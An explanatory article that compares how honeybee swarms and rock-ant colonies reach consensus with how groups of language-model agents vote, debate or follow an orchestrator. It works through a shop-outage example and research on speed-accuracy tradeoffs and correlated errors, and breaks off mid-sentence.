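# Speed and accuracy in group decisions by AI agents: what insect colonies teach about reaching consensus

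## How insect colonies and groups of AI agents reach a decision

In collective decision-making, a group settles on one option without any single member choosing for the rest. Honeybee swarms do this when they pick a hollow tree to live in, as do ant colonies when they leave a damaged nest and people on juries and committees. Software engineers now also build groups of AI agents that make decisions this way. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that has learned to write replies from vast amounts of text, works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching files or running commands, and reading the results. Engineers put several agents on one task hoping the group will catch mistakes that one agent would make. The designer has to decide how much checking and discussion the agents should do before they settle on an answer.

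Groups that check their options more usually make fewer errors but take longer to decide, which biologists call the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Insect colonies are good for studying it because an observer can mark every member, count visits to every option, and change the options to see what happens.

We will use one example of AI agents alongside the insects. The checkout page of an online shop stops working, and the company assigns ten AI agents to find out why. The three candidate causes are a software release that went live twenty minutes earlier, a database that has run out of connections, and a fault at the outside firm that processes card payments. The true cause is the database, but no agent knows this at the start. Each cause needs a different repair (undoing the release, raising the database's connection limit, or switching to a backup payment firm), and the shop can't sell anything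 until someone makes the right repair.

### The best-of-n problem

Researchers in swarm robotics, who write control rules for large groups of simple robots, have a formal name for this kind of task. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms*, a 2017 survey by Gabriele Valentini, Eliseo Ferrante and Marco Dorigo, sets it out as follows. A group of N members faces n options. Each option i has a quality ρᵢ, on a scale that runs from just above 0 up to 1, and a cost σᵢ, which is the average time that one member needs to take one sample of that quality. The group has made a collective decision once M members favour the same option, where

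M ≥ (1 − δ)N

and δ is a tolerance that the designer sets at zero or well below one half. With ten agents and δ = 0.2, eight have to agree. With δ = 0 all ten do, and the survey reserves the word "consensus" for that case.

The outage has three candidate causes, so n is 3. A cause's quality is how well it explains the errors in the shop's logs, and its cost is the number of minutes an agent needs to check it once. Any one check can be wrong, because logs are ambiguous and agents can misread them, much as a single insect can misjudge a cavity.

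The time an option takes affects the group's decision even when no member measures it. Some ants find the shorter of two paths to food without comparing their lengths, because ants on the short path complete more trips and so lay down more scent. This works well when the quicker option is also the better one. The survey calls quality and cost (here, time) "antagonistic" when they favor different options. The outage is probably such a case, because an agent can read the release notes in a minute but needs much longer to dig out the database's connection history. Without intervention, the group will therefore hear more about the release.

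The comparison with nest-hunting is imperfect because a mediocre cavity still shelters a colony, while a wrong diagnosis leaves the checkout broken. A diagnosis is either true or false, so its "quality" means the strength of the evidence for it, and the second-best diagnosis may be useless.

Biologists judge a group decision by its time, accuracy and cohesion. Time runs from the start of the search to commitment, and accuracy is how often the group picks the best option. *Speed-cohesion trade-offs in collective decision making in ants* (Franks, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) defines cohesion as the degree to which the group remains a single entity as a result of its decision. Cohesion is easy to overlook in software. If one agent undoes the release while another changes the database settings, the group has split, and even if the checkout works again, nobody can tell which change fixed it.

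### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

In late spring a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen and about half the workers leave the hive, cluster on a nearby branch, and look for a new home. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006, *American Scientist*) describes this search, drawing on a decade of the researchers' own observations and experiments. A swarm may hold 10,000 bees, but only a few hundred act as scouts and inspect possible homes themselves. The others stay quiet and save energy. Scouts favour a cavity of more than 20 litres with an entrance smaller than 30 square centimetres, several metres above the ground and facing south.

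A scout that finds a promising cavity inspects it, flies back, and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back to her starting point, and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and its duration indicates the distance. Scouts repeat the circuit more times for better sites. After her first visit, a scout tends to dance 100 or more circuits for a first-rate cavity and about a dozen for a mediocre one. Longer dances draw more followers, so the better site gains visitors faster. This process, in which an option's existing supporters win it more supporters, is called recruitment.

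A recruit flies to the cavity, inspects it herself, and dances only if she also finds it good. One bee's overestimate can therefore spread only through recruits who also overrate the cavity when they inspect it.

A scout dances about 15 fewer circuits each time she returns from her site. Seeley and his co-authors compare two bees. One starts at 90 circuits and dances 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while the other starts at 30 and dances 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance thus leads to a sevenfold difference in total circuits. More generally, a bee that starts at s circuits and drops 15 each time dances about s(s + 15)/30 in all, so the total grows roughly with the square of the starting number.

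As dances fade, sites also lose old supporters. A bee that has stopped dancing for a site soon stops visiting it, and about 80 percent of the time she gives up dancing for good instead of taking up another site. New supporters must come from a limited number of uncommitted scouts, so growth at one site leaves fewer for the others. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes how bees also act directly on dancers for rival sites by giving them stop signals, each a brief buzz and head-butt. A dancer that receives several of these signals becomes uncommitted again.

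This can take days. One swarm that the researchers filmed in July 1997 danced for about 16 hours over three days and considered 11 sites. No site dominated during the first half, but in the last few hours every dance was for the same one.

Honeybee swarms sometimes leave before their dancers agree on a nest site. The German zoologist Martin Lindauer, who discovered in the 1950s that dancers on a swarm were reporting nest sites, saw 2 of 19 swarms take off while dancers still disagreed. Seeley and Visscher (2003) followed this up in *Choosing a home* with four swarms on a nearly treeless island off Maine. They gave each swarm two nest boxes, counted the bees at both every five minutes, and recorded the sounds inside the cluster. In one swarm, preparations for flight began twice while the dancing was almost evenly divided. The start of preparations coincided with the presence of 10 to 15 or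 more bees at one of the boxes. Biologists call such a threshold a quorum.

That result was a correlation, so the researchers also ran an experiment to reduce crowding. They placed five identical boxes side by side, which spread the scouts out and kept any single box from filling up. The swarms took an average of 442 minutes from discovery to take-off, compared with 196 minutes when the same swarms had a single box. The experiment used only four swarms, but all four were slower with five boxes. The delay is hard to explain if the bees were responding only to agreement among dancers.

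Once a quorum has formed, scouts return to the cluster and press themselves against other bees while vibrating their wing muscles. This piping prompts the quiet majority to warm up for flight. The warm-up usually takes an hour or more, which in most cases is long enough for the remaining disagreement to die out. *Initiation of Absconding-Swarm Emigration in the Social Wasp Polybia occidentalis*, which also reviews how honeybee swarms depart, describes how excited bees then set off the launch by running in zigzags through the cluster, and how scouts streak through the flying swarm toward the new home.

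The bees start to commit to a site once they reach a quorum, but they need near agreement to complete the move. Seeley and his co-authors occasionally saw a swarm launch while scouts were still dancing strongly for several sites. Each time, the swarm could not fly away, and such a swarm apparently has to settle again and resume its search until one site predominates.

Swarms seem to choose well, though the evidence comes from small experiments. When offered four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, they chose the large box in four out of five trials, even though scouts never found it first.

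### How a Temnothorax colony moves house

The rock ant, *Temnothorax albipennis*, lives in fragile places such as rock crevices and hollow twigs, so its colonies often have to move. Biologists can stage a move in a laboratory dish, which makes it easier to repeat than a bee swarm's. *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* (Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks, 2010) describes how a colony moves. After the nest breaks, a minority of workers scout for a new site. A scout that judges a site suitable goes back and leads one nestmate to it, a slow procedure called a tandem run. The follower assesses the site herself and may then lead others.

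The worse a nest site is, the longer an ant waits before recruiting other ants to it, according to *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, a paper that compares house-hunting in ants and bees. Good sites therefore fill faster, even though the scouts at a good site may never meet those at a poor one.

When enough ants are present in the new nest, scouts stop leading nestmates there in tandem runs and start carrying them, along with the brood. Stephen Pratt and colleagues found in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration* (2002) that carrying moves ants at three times the rate of tandem runs. They also found that only a third of the workers ever recruit in a given move, while the passive majority is carried. The switch is abrupt, and *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information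 Use in Ants* describes the probability of carrying as a sharply non-linear function of the number of ants already inside. Once enough ants are there, an ant relies on their presence rather than on her own inspection.

Pratt and colleagues used a model to show why a quorum helps. Few ants have the chance to compare two sites directly, so the colony cannot depend on a well-informed individual. With a quorum, the colony does not begin the laborious work of moving to a site until enough visitors have independently accepted it.

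Ants move to a new nest gradually, so a colony can end up split between two nests, whereas a swarm of bees leaves all at once. Stroeymeyt and colleagues gave 33 ant colonies a choice between two equally good new nests, and every colony split when both nests were unfamiliar. Franks and colleagues varied how urgently 32 colonies had to move while keeping accuracy constant. Colonies under pressure decided quickly but split more, while those with more time stayed together much better.

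A colony can partly avoid the tradeoff between speed and accuracy by doing some of the work beforehand. In another experiment, Stroeymeyt and colleagues let colonies spend a week exploring an arena with one good and one mediocre nest while their own nest was still intact. When they later had to move, these colonies finished sooner and favoured the good nest more strongly than the same colonies did without the preview. They were also somewhat more cohesive, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. It is fairly safe to extrapolate from ants that the shop's agents would benefit from having an up-to-date map of the system and a record of its normal behaviour before anything fails.

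### Four ways for AI agents to decide together

Engineers built parts of the insect procedure into robots before language models were widely used. In *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues, 2016), 100 small robots chose between two sites, one twice as good as the other. Half the robots initially favoured each site. Each robot visited the site it favoured, measured its quality, returned, and broadcast its preference for a time proportional to that quality. It then adopted the majority preference among itself and its neighbours. This majority rule gave faster but less accurate decisions than an earlier rule in which each robot copied one random neighbour.

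In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2026) study a rule closer to the one bees use. A robot that receives a conflicting opinion first becomes uncommitted, and only uncommitted robots can adopt a new opinion. Robots like these store and transmit one option at a time. Language-model agents can consider all three causes of an outage at once, quote evidence, and argue, so they can be organised in several ways.

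**Independent samples with a vote.** Each of the ten agents investigates the outage without seeing what the others conclude, and a short program counts the answers. If six name the database, three the release and one the payment firm, the database wins. The agents act as scouts if they open the logs themselves. No agent recruits another, and the designer sets the share of votes needed for a quorum. A version that needs less computation puts the same question to one model ten times. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) examines pooling many estimates from language models and treats it as a form of swarm intelligence. Its first results are encouraging but come from small samples and a narrow range of tasks. Most students of animal behaviour would use another term. O'Bryan, Beier and Salas (2020), in *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study*, a paper on human teams, keep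 "swarm intelligence" for groups whose members combine information by interacting, and "wisdom of the crowd" for independent estimates that a central party collects, which would include a vote among agents.

In a debate, the agents answer, read each other's answers and revise, usually for a number of rounds that the designer has fixed. Suppose five agents first blame the release, four the database and one the payment firm. An agent in the database camp then posts a record showing that connections ran out four minutes before the first failed purchase. Two supporters of the release open the record, confirm the times and change their answers. After another round, eight agents name the database, the discussion stops, and the system raises the connection limit. This example has every part of the insect procedure, with scouts (the agents that looked at logs), recruitment (the posted record and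 the checks it prompted), a quorum (eight out of ten) and commitment (the change to the database).

If the two agents skipped their checks, the procedure would look much the same from outside, but the agents would be like recruited bees that follow a dance without visiting the cavity. Agents in a debate also know more about each other than insects do. O'Bryan and colleagues point out that members of human teams often have information about the state of the whole group, whereas animals in a self-organised group respond without attention to the overall pattern. An agent that reads nine other answers is like a member of a human team, because it can respond to how many agents gave each answer as well as to the evidence. This is one way lock-in can happen, where a group keeps to an early choice because its members follow one another.

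In an agentic pipeline, agents pass work along and act on the result, with or without a human check. The simplest kind is a chain. For example, one agent collects the logs, a second names the cause, a third writes the repair and a fourth applies it, each working from what the previous one passed on. A chain is quick and divides the labour sensibly, but it is a weak way to decide because it has only one scout, no agents supporting a rival option, and in effect a quorum of one. If the first agent collects only the release notes, the second will blame the release and the fourth will undo it.

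An **orchestrator** is a lead agent that sends others to investigate, reads their reports and makes the decision. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses a similar arrangement in its experiments, where a "representative agent" is told to review all the other agents' responses and form one final conclusion. No insect has this job. Seeley and his co-authors consider it one of the swarm's strengths that no small group of bees leads or dominates the choice. An orchestrator can compare all the options side by side, which hardly any ant does, but it relies on other agents' reports of them. If it misreads the reports, or if three of them repeat the same bad log entry, no later inspection will catch the error before the repair is made.

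Whether any of these groups is worth its expense is a separate matter. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, argue that much reported progress confuses the benefit of working together with the benefit of spending more computation. They propose a measure that they call collaboration gain,

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

where Φ_M is the performance of the group and Φ_S is the best that a single agent can achieve on the same total budget. If the ten agents find the right cause in 84 of 100 rehearsed outages and one agent with ten times the usual budget finds it in 80, then Γ is 1.05. A value of 1 or below means that the organisation has added nothing. The single agent may use the best strategy available to it short of collaboration. On a natural reading that includes answering many times and taking a vote, which would make the plain vote the standard for the other arrangements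 to beat. The measure is a proposal, and it covers waiting time or cohesion only if the evaluator builds them into Φ.

### Which parts correspond

Researchers can easily borrow insect terms without copying the mechanism behind them. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025), subtitled "a new frontier or a conceptual stretch", includes prompts that tell a language model it is an ant choosing between a short and a long path. One other agent updates the scent levels, and another makes the scent evaporate. Real scent evaporates on its own, and real ants aren't told to explore at first and exploit later. In the table below, a pair is close if the AI part does the same job as the insect part for the same reason, and loose if the two are alike mainly in result or name.

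| In the colony | In the group of AI agents | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A scout inspects a cavity | An agent opens the logs or runs a test | Close, unless the agent answers from somebody else's summary |
| A better site earns a longer dance or a prompter tandem run | An agent argues harder for a better-supported cause | Loose: nothing ties emphasis to evidence unless the designer adds a rule |
| A recruit inspects the site before she recruits others | An agent repeats the check before it endorses a cause | Close where the procedure demands the check |
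| Dances fade with each return | Endorsements expire unless agents renew them | Loose: text in a shared record stays until something removes it |
| An uncommitted scout | An agent that may answer "not yet known" | Close |
| A stop signal | An objection that moves a rival's supporter back to "not yet known" | Loose: an objection carries reasons, a stop signal only inhibits |
| A quorum at one site | The number of agreeing agents that ends the discussion | Close as a threshold, though a program counts exactly and insects estimate |
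| Take-off, or the switch to carrying | The system applies the repair | Close, if the agents have authority to act |
| No counterpart | An orchestrator that reads every report | None |

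## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of error

Before choosing between a vote, a debate and an orchestrator, a designer needs to know the cost of a mistake and the cost of one more sample, whether that is another agent's verdict or another round of discussion. Suppose the shop's agents have ruled out the payment firm, leaving the release and the database as possible causes. The shop loses $100 in sales for each minute the checkout is down, and a check takes an agent one minute. If the agents undo the release by mistake, they lose twenty minutes applying the repair, watching it fail and putting the release back, but they then know the database is at fault. A check therefore costs about $100 and an error about $2,000. An error would cost far more if nobody could undo the repair, as when an agent restores the database from last night's backup and loses the day's orders.

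Taking a sample can also do harm. Aguirre, Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated 50 robots that had to agree which of two areas was safer. A robot had to wait in an area to learn how often dangerous events occurred there, so the researchers set its waiting time to catch about one event per visit. The shop's agents face a mild version of this problem, since each test query takes up a connection on a database that is already short of them.

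### Stopping when one option leads by k votes

Once the designer has estimated how much harm a delay and an error would each do, the agents can report one at a time while a program counts the votes and stops as soon as one of the two options leads by k votes. This is a simple form of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the votes are independent, and each is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p.

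To find the error rate, take any run of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and flip every vote in it. The flipped run ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The two runs are equally long, but the original has k more right votes than wrong ones and the flipped run has k more wrong than right, so the original is (p/q)^k times as likely. Since every run has such a twin, the odds of stopping at the right answer are (p/q)^k to 1, and the chance of error is

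e = 1 / (1 + (p/q)^k)

The expected number of votes follows from the average lead. Each vote moves the right answer's lead by p − q on average. When the count stops, that lead is +k with probability 1 − e and −k with probability e, which averages k(1 − 2e). Dividing the distance by the average step gives

expected votes = k(1 − 2e) / (p − q)

The table shows this calculation for agents that are right six times in ten, with costs expressed as multiples of the cost of one vote.

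| Lead k | Chance of error | Expected votes | Total cost if an error costs 100 | Total cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 1.0 | 41.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 30.8% | 3.8 | 34.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 22.9% | 8.1 | 31.0 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 16.5% | 13.4 | 29.9 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 11.6% | 19.2 | 30.8 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 8.1% | 25.2 | 33.2 | 26.8 |

If an error costs 100, waiting for a lead of 4 votes is cheapest. If it costs 20, as in the shop, it is cheapest to act on one agent's word, even though that agent will be wrong four times in ten. Tossing a coin would cost 10 on average, so the single check saves only a little, and further checks cost more than they save. If an error costs 1,000, the best lead rises to 11, which takes about 54 votes on average.

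Rough estimates of the harm from delay and error are good enough, because the total harm hardly differs between leads of 3, 4 and 5. The quality of each check matters more, because voting magnifies the agents' tendency to be right or wrong. If agents are right eight times in ten, a lead of 3 brings the error down to 1.5 percent after fewer than five votes on average, so an agent that spends longer on the database's connection history may be more useful than several that skim it. If agents are right only four times in ten, perhaps because the release looks suspicious, a lead of 4 produces the wrong answer 83.5 percent of the time.

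Stopping at a lead also takes fewer votes on average than polling a panel of fixed size. A lead of 4 gives a 16.5 percent error rate with 13.4 votes on average, while a panel would need 23 votes to match it. The panel needs more because it keeps voting even when one option is already far ahead. Among all procedures with a given error rate, Wald's test needs the fewest votes on average. That guarantee assumes two options and independent votes, but agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

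Taking votes one by one saves computation but takes longer. In *An Extra Dimension to Decision-Making in Animals*, De Froment, Rubenstein and Levin (2014) argue that biologists have studied speed and accuracy but overlooked how much effort an animal spends per unit of time. When time is short, an animal that can search harder gives up less accuracy than one that can only stop sooner. Software agents can easily increase their effort by working in parallel. Ten agents that check at once finish in the same minute as one, so each extra vote costs perhaps a dollar of computation instead of $100 in sales, and a much larger vote is worthwhile when an error would cost $2,000. Parallel work helps debate less, because every round has to wait for the one before it.

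### Being right and choosing well

Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues argued in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (2009) that insect colonies may come close to the sequential test. Populations of scouts accumulate evidence for rival options until one population reaches a threshold, as populations of neurons do in a primate brain. A higher threshold, like a larger k, makes the decision slower but more accurate, and ants appear to use this tradeoff when they lower their quorum under threat. The argument rests on mathematical models of colonies, in which the populations have to compete directly with each other.

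One of the same researchers later questioned whether accuracy was the right thing to optimise. Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, start from the cost that Wald's test minimises,

cost = c₁ × decision time + c₂ × error rate

where c₁ is the price of a unit of time and c₂ the price of an error. The totals in the table above are this sum with c₁ set to 1. The formula suits a laboratory experiment in which a subject earns a reward only for the correct choice. A foraging animal, however, gets the value of whatever food it picks, whether or not something better was available. If two options are equally good, neither choice is an error, so only the time term still matters and the animal should take either one at once. Wald's test does badly here. With p at one half, the expected number of votes is k², so a lead of 4 takes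 16 votes on average to produce the equivalent of a coin toss.

Pirrone and colleagues think most natural decisions, including the choice of a nest, are value-based in this way. They make an exception for life-or-death decisions such as whether to flee from a possible predator, where the animal weighs a lost meal against being eaten. They also point to a model in which a honeybee swarm holds out for a better site when two sites are equally poor, but picks one at random when both are good.

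Marshall and Reina (2024) explain in *On aims and methods of collective animal behaviour* that the best rule also depends on how delay does harm. If every minute of delay does the same harm, a version of the sequential test is best even for value-based decisions, and it does not depend on how good the options are overall. If waiting instead risks losing the option, because a rival colony may take the nest, that test is no longer best, and the decision-maker should choose faster when the options are better. Computing bills are the first kind of harm and the risk that a cheap flight sells out is the second, so an agent that has found two good fares should stop comparing and book one.

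Whether a mistake does any harm depends on the task. Diagnosing the outage, doing a calculation, answering a question of fact and judging whether code contains a security hole are accuracy-based decisions. Choosing a supplier, a headline or one of several working designs is value-based. A single job can contain both kinds. Once the shop's agents know that the database is at fault, they have to choose whether to allow 300 connections or 400. If either limit would reopen the checkout, debating the choice only prolongs the outage. Many plans mix the two kinds, with a large number of adequate versions and a few ruinous ones. In those cases it makes sense to use the checks to rule out the ruinous versions, then choose quickly among the rest.

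In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three language models discuss 50 political and social opinion questions with no right answer, under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Members reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies under friendly instructions and in 10 to 19 percent under hostile ones. But in more than nine comparisons out of ten, a member ended with the option it had picked before the debate. Qian did not measure whether the answers improved, and the discussion may have produced better reasons for the same choices. Still, a designer who needs only the choices could get nearly the same ones from the opening answers.

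### Groups against single agents and plain votes

Most studies of AI groups use questions with one right answer, so their results apply to accuracy-based decisions. Debate gained its reputation in 2023, when Yilun Du and colleagues reported that it improved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's performance on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Later researchers asked whether the gains came from the discussion or from the extra answers.

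Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects in *Debate or Vote*. They gave five copies of a small language model questions from seven benchmarks and counted the votes before any discussion. They then let the agents debate for two, three or five rounds under several arrangements. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72 percent for a single agent, 66 to 74 percent for the debates and 77 percent for the vote. With Llama 3.1-8B, it was 62 percent for a single agent, 57 to 70 percent for the debates and 72 percent for the vote. The vote also required less computation because it involved no discussion.

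The averages conceal differences between types of question. In the Qwen experiment, much of the vote's advantage came from simple arithmetic. The vote scored 99 percent there, while the usual form of debate, in which every agent reads every other, scored 76 percent or less. Excluding arithmetic, the plain vote and the two-round version of this debate both averaged about 73 percent. Debate was slightly ahead on medical and commonsense questions. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared ways of ending a debate and found a similar divide. Voting improved results on reasoning tasks by 13.2 percent, and requiring consensus improved them on knowledge tasks by 2.8 percent.

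Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why debate adds so little. In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the tally, and adds its neighbours' answers to the tally after each round. This is like drawing a ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour. If six balls in ten are red, the expected share of red afterwards is still 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6. Individual debates drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average belief in the right answer across debates stays the same, a property that makes the process a martingale. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy was indeed almost flat from round to round.

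The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. An agent that opens the database record and sees the connections run out is checking evidence, which the urn model leaves out. When Choi and colleagues let agents keep any correct answer, accuracy on a formal logic benchmark after five rounds rose from 50 to 68 percent. No real system has the answer key, but the experiment shows how much a group could gain from a reliable way to recognise correct answers.

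In a larger test of 23 open models, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers, so that both methods used the same number of answers. On the four tasks that a program could score, single agents averaged 80.4 percent, debate 84.4 and voting 84.8. The debates took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that suppliers charge for. Teams that mixed different models scored about one point below a vote among the same models.

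In these experiments, discussion led mixed teams to overturn 64 percent of wrong first-round majorities and teams of identical agents to overturn 43 percent, but independent answers corrected at least as many errors for less money. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long transcripts had silently exceeded the amount of text the models could read, which made debate look worse than it was. Fixing this turned debate's deficit of 1.8 points into a tie. Other comparisons may contain the same fault.

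Reading takes up room even when nothing overflows. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied agents that have one fixed window of tokens for both reading and thinking. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, fixed instructions take c and each message from another agent takes m, then an agent in a group of n has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for its own reasoning. Take a window of 1,200 tokens, a question of 100, instructions of 50 and messages of 200. An agent alone has 1,050 tokens to think with, and an agent in a group of five has 250.

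Across 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size, plain voting matched or beat debate in 93 percent. Voting's lead was statistically clear in 57 percent, and debate's in only 0.5 percent. The gap was 42 percentage points in a window of 1,200 tokens but less than one point at 6,000, so the result is little evidence against debate when the window is large. Nguyen and colleagues note that Wunderlich and colleagues found the opposite ranking when each agent had its own context.

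In their comparison with a single agent, the single agent did as well as the debating group, or better, in 47 percent of the combinations. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a group is worthwhile only when each agent is more likely to give the right answer than the most popular wrong one. The designer can estimate this by testing one agent repeatedly on old cases, without running a debate. In 81 percent of cases in their experiments, such tests correctly predicted whether the right answer was the more likely one.

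Money saved on extra agents can also pay for a single agent to think longer or check its work repeatedly. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one Qwen agent told to work carefully and try several approaches scored 66.7 percent on a set of hard knowledge questions using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7 percent using 17,401. The same instruction made a Ministral model worse at hard arithmetic, where repeated self-correction without discussion worked far better than either the instruction or debate. Average results can also hide cases where debate is worthwhile. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting, made up of many wins and losses that largely cancel out.

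Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that members of a group write after reading C. Because the messages contain nothing about the answer that was not already in C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A perfect reader of C would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of M.

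To test this, Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five kinds of group the same number of tokens for thinking, on questions that require several facts in sequence. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. The budget did not count the tokens agents spent reading, so the comparison, if anything, favored the groups.

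Real models miss things when they read, and in theory a group can catch up with a single agent when the record is long or full of distractions. A study of failure diagnosis, the task closest to the shop's, fits this exception. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents in a failed system to identify which part had caused the failure. Each agent reviewed the session independently and voted in private. Their vote beat a single evaluator that read the whole history in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 50 percentage points. When the agents read each other's assessments before voting, they tended to agree on the same part, often the wrong one. However, the group made many more model calls than the evaluator, so the result does not show that a group does better with the same amount of compute.

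Tasks that require action complicate the comparison further, because agents have to search, use tools and respond to what they find. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations of single agents and teams on six benchmarks of this kind, with equal computing budgets. On average, using a team lowered performance by a relative 0.3 percent, but the effect varied widely. On financial analysis, a team under an orchestrator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent, a relative gain of 81 percent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every type of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst succeeded 17 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the single agent.

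The difference depended on whether the work could be divided. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third examined operations. In the game, each step depended on the last, and a team of three split the job into looking up a recipe, checking the inventory and crafting the object, although only the crafting needed an agent of its own. Teams also took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as one agent, which matters when every minute of delay loses sales. The study is not evidence against plain voting, because its "independent" teams joined their members' outputs together without counting votes.

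Kim and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent succeeds more than 45 percent of the time. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers derive it from two estimated coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. There is stronger support for the broader pattern that teams help least where one agent already does well. This pattern suggests that teams will help less as models improve, and the strongest models in these tests, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available.

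Fixing the shop's outage involves both kinds of work. Three agents can read the release notes, the connection history and the payment firm's error codes at the same time, which shortens the search. The steps of the repair depend on one another, so one agent should carry them out alone.

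## Getting independent judgements before agents confer

Adding agents to a group makes its decisions more accurate only if the agents make different mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet described the ideal case in his jury theorem of 1785. A group chooses between two answers, and every member has the same chance p of being right, where p is above one half but below 1. If the members err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 73 percent of the time in a group of nine and 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

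Agents' judgements are independent here if, for a given true answer, learning that one agent got it wrong doesn't make it more likely that another did. Independent agents can still agree often, because good evidence leads them all to the same answer. Errors with a common cause break this independence. For example, a misleading log entry that fools one of the shop's agents will probably fool several of the others.

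### What ten similar agents are worth

Statisticians measure the loss by asking how many independent votes would be as informative as the correlated ones. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that a single vote has variance p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between any two agents' scores, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the average of N such votes:

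p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of n independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. The two variances are equal when

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

and this n is the effective group size. Ten agents with r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent votes. Adding ninety more barely helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/r.

| Error correlation r | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Limit |
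|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

*Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental, 2026) compares ant colonies with random forests, a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Averaging helps less when the trees make similar errors, so the forest's designer makes them less alike. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and may use only some of the variables at each step. This can make individual trees less accurate, but it improves their average.

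The effective size describes how far the share of right votes strays from its average, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose agents must choose between two possible causes of each outage. In a quarter of outages, a misleading log leads every agent to the wrong cause, and in the rest each agent is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently. Each agent is then right 60 percent of the time overall, and r is exactly 0.5. A majority of nine is right about as often as it would be with nine independent agents of the same individual accuracy, but it can't be right more than 75 percent of the time, however many agents vote. All nine agree on the right cause in 10 percent of outages and on the wrong one in 25 percent, so a unanimous verdict is wrong about 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for nine independent agents.

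Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that in a group of three or more, you can't work out from the correlations between pairs how often every member is wrong on the same case. That rate limits the accuracy of any vote, since a vote can't pick an answer that nobody gave. A designer has to measure the rate directly, on old cases with known answers.

### How bees share a search but not a verdict

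Honeybee scouts influence one another heavily, which would seem to break Condorcet's condition. List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, built a simulation to explain why swarms choose well anyway. In each time step, a scout that is not dancing finds site j with probability

pⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ

where πⱼ is her chance of finding the site unaided and fⱼ is the share of scouts already dancing for it. The weight λ is 0 if scouts ignore the dances and 1 if the dances alone decide where they go. Having found the site, she inspects it and dances for a time

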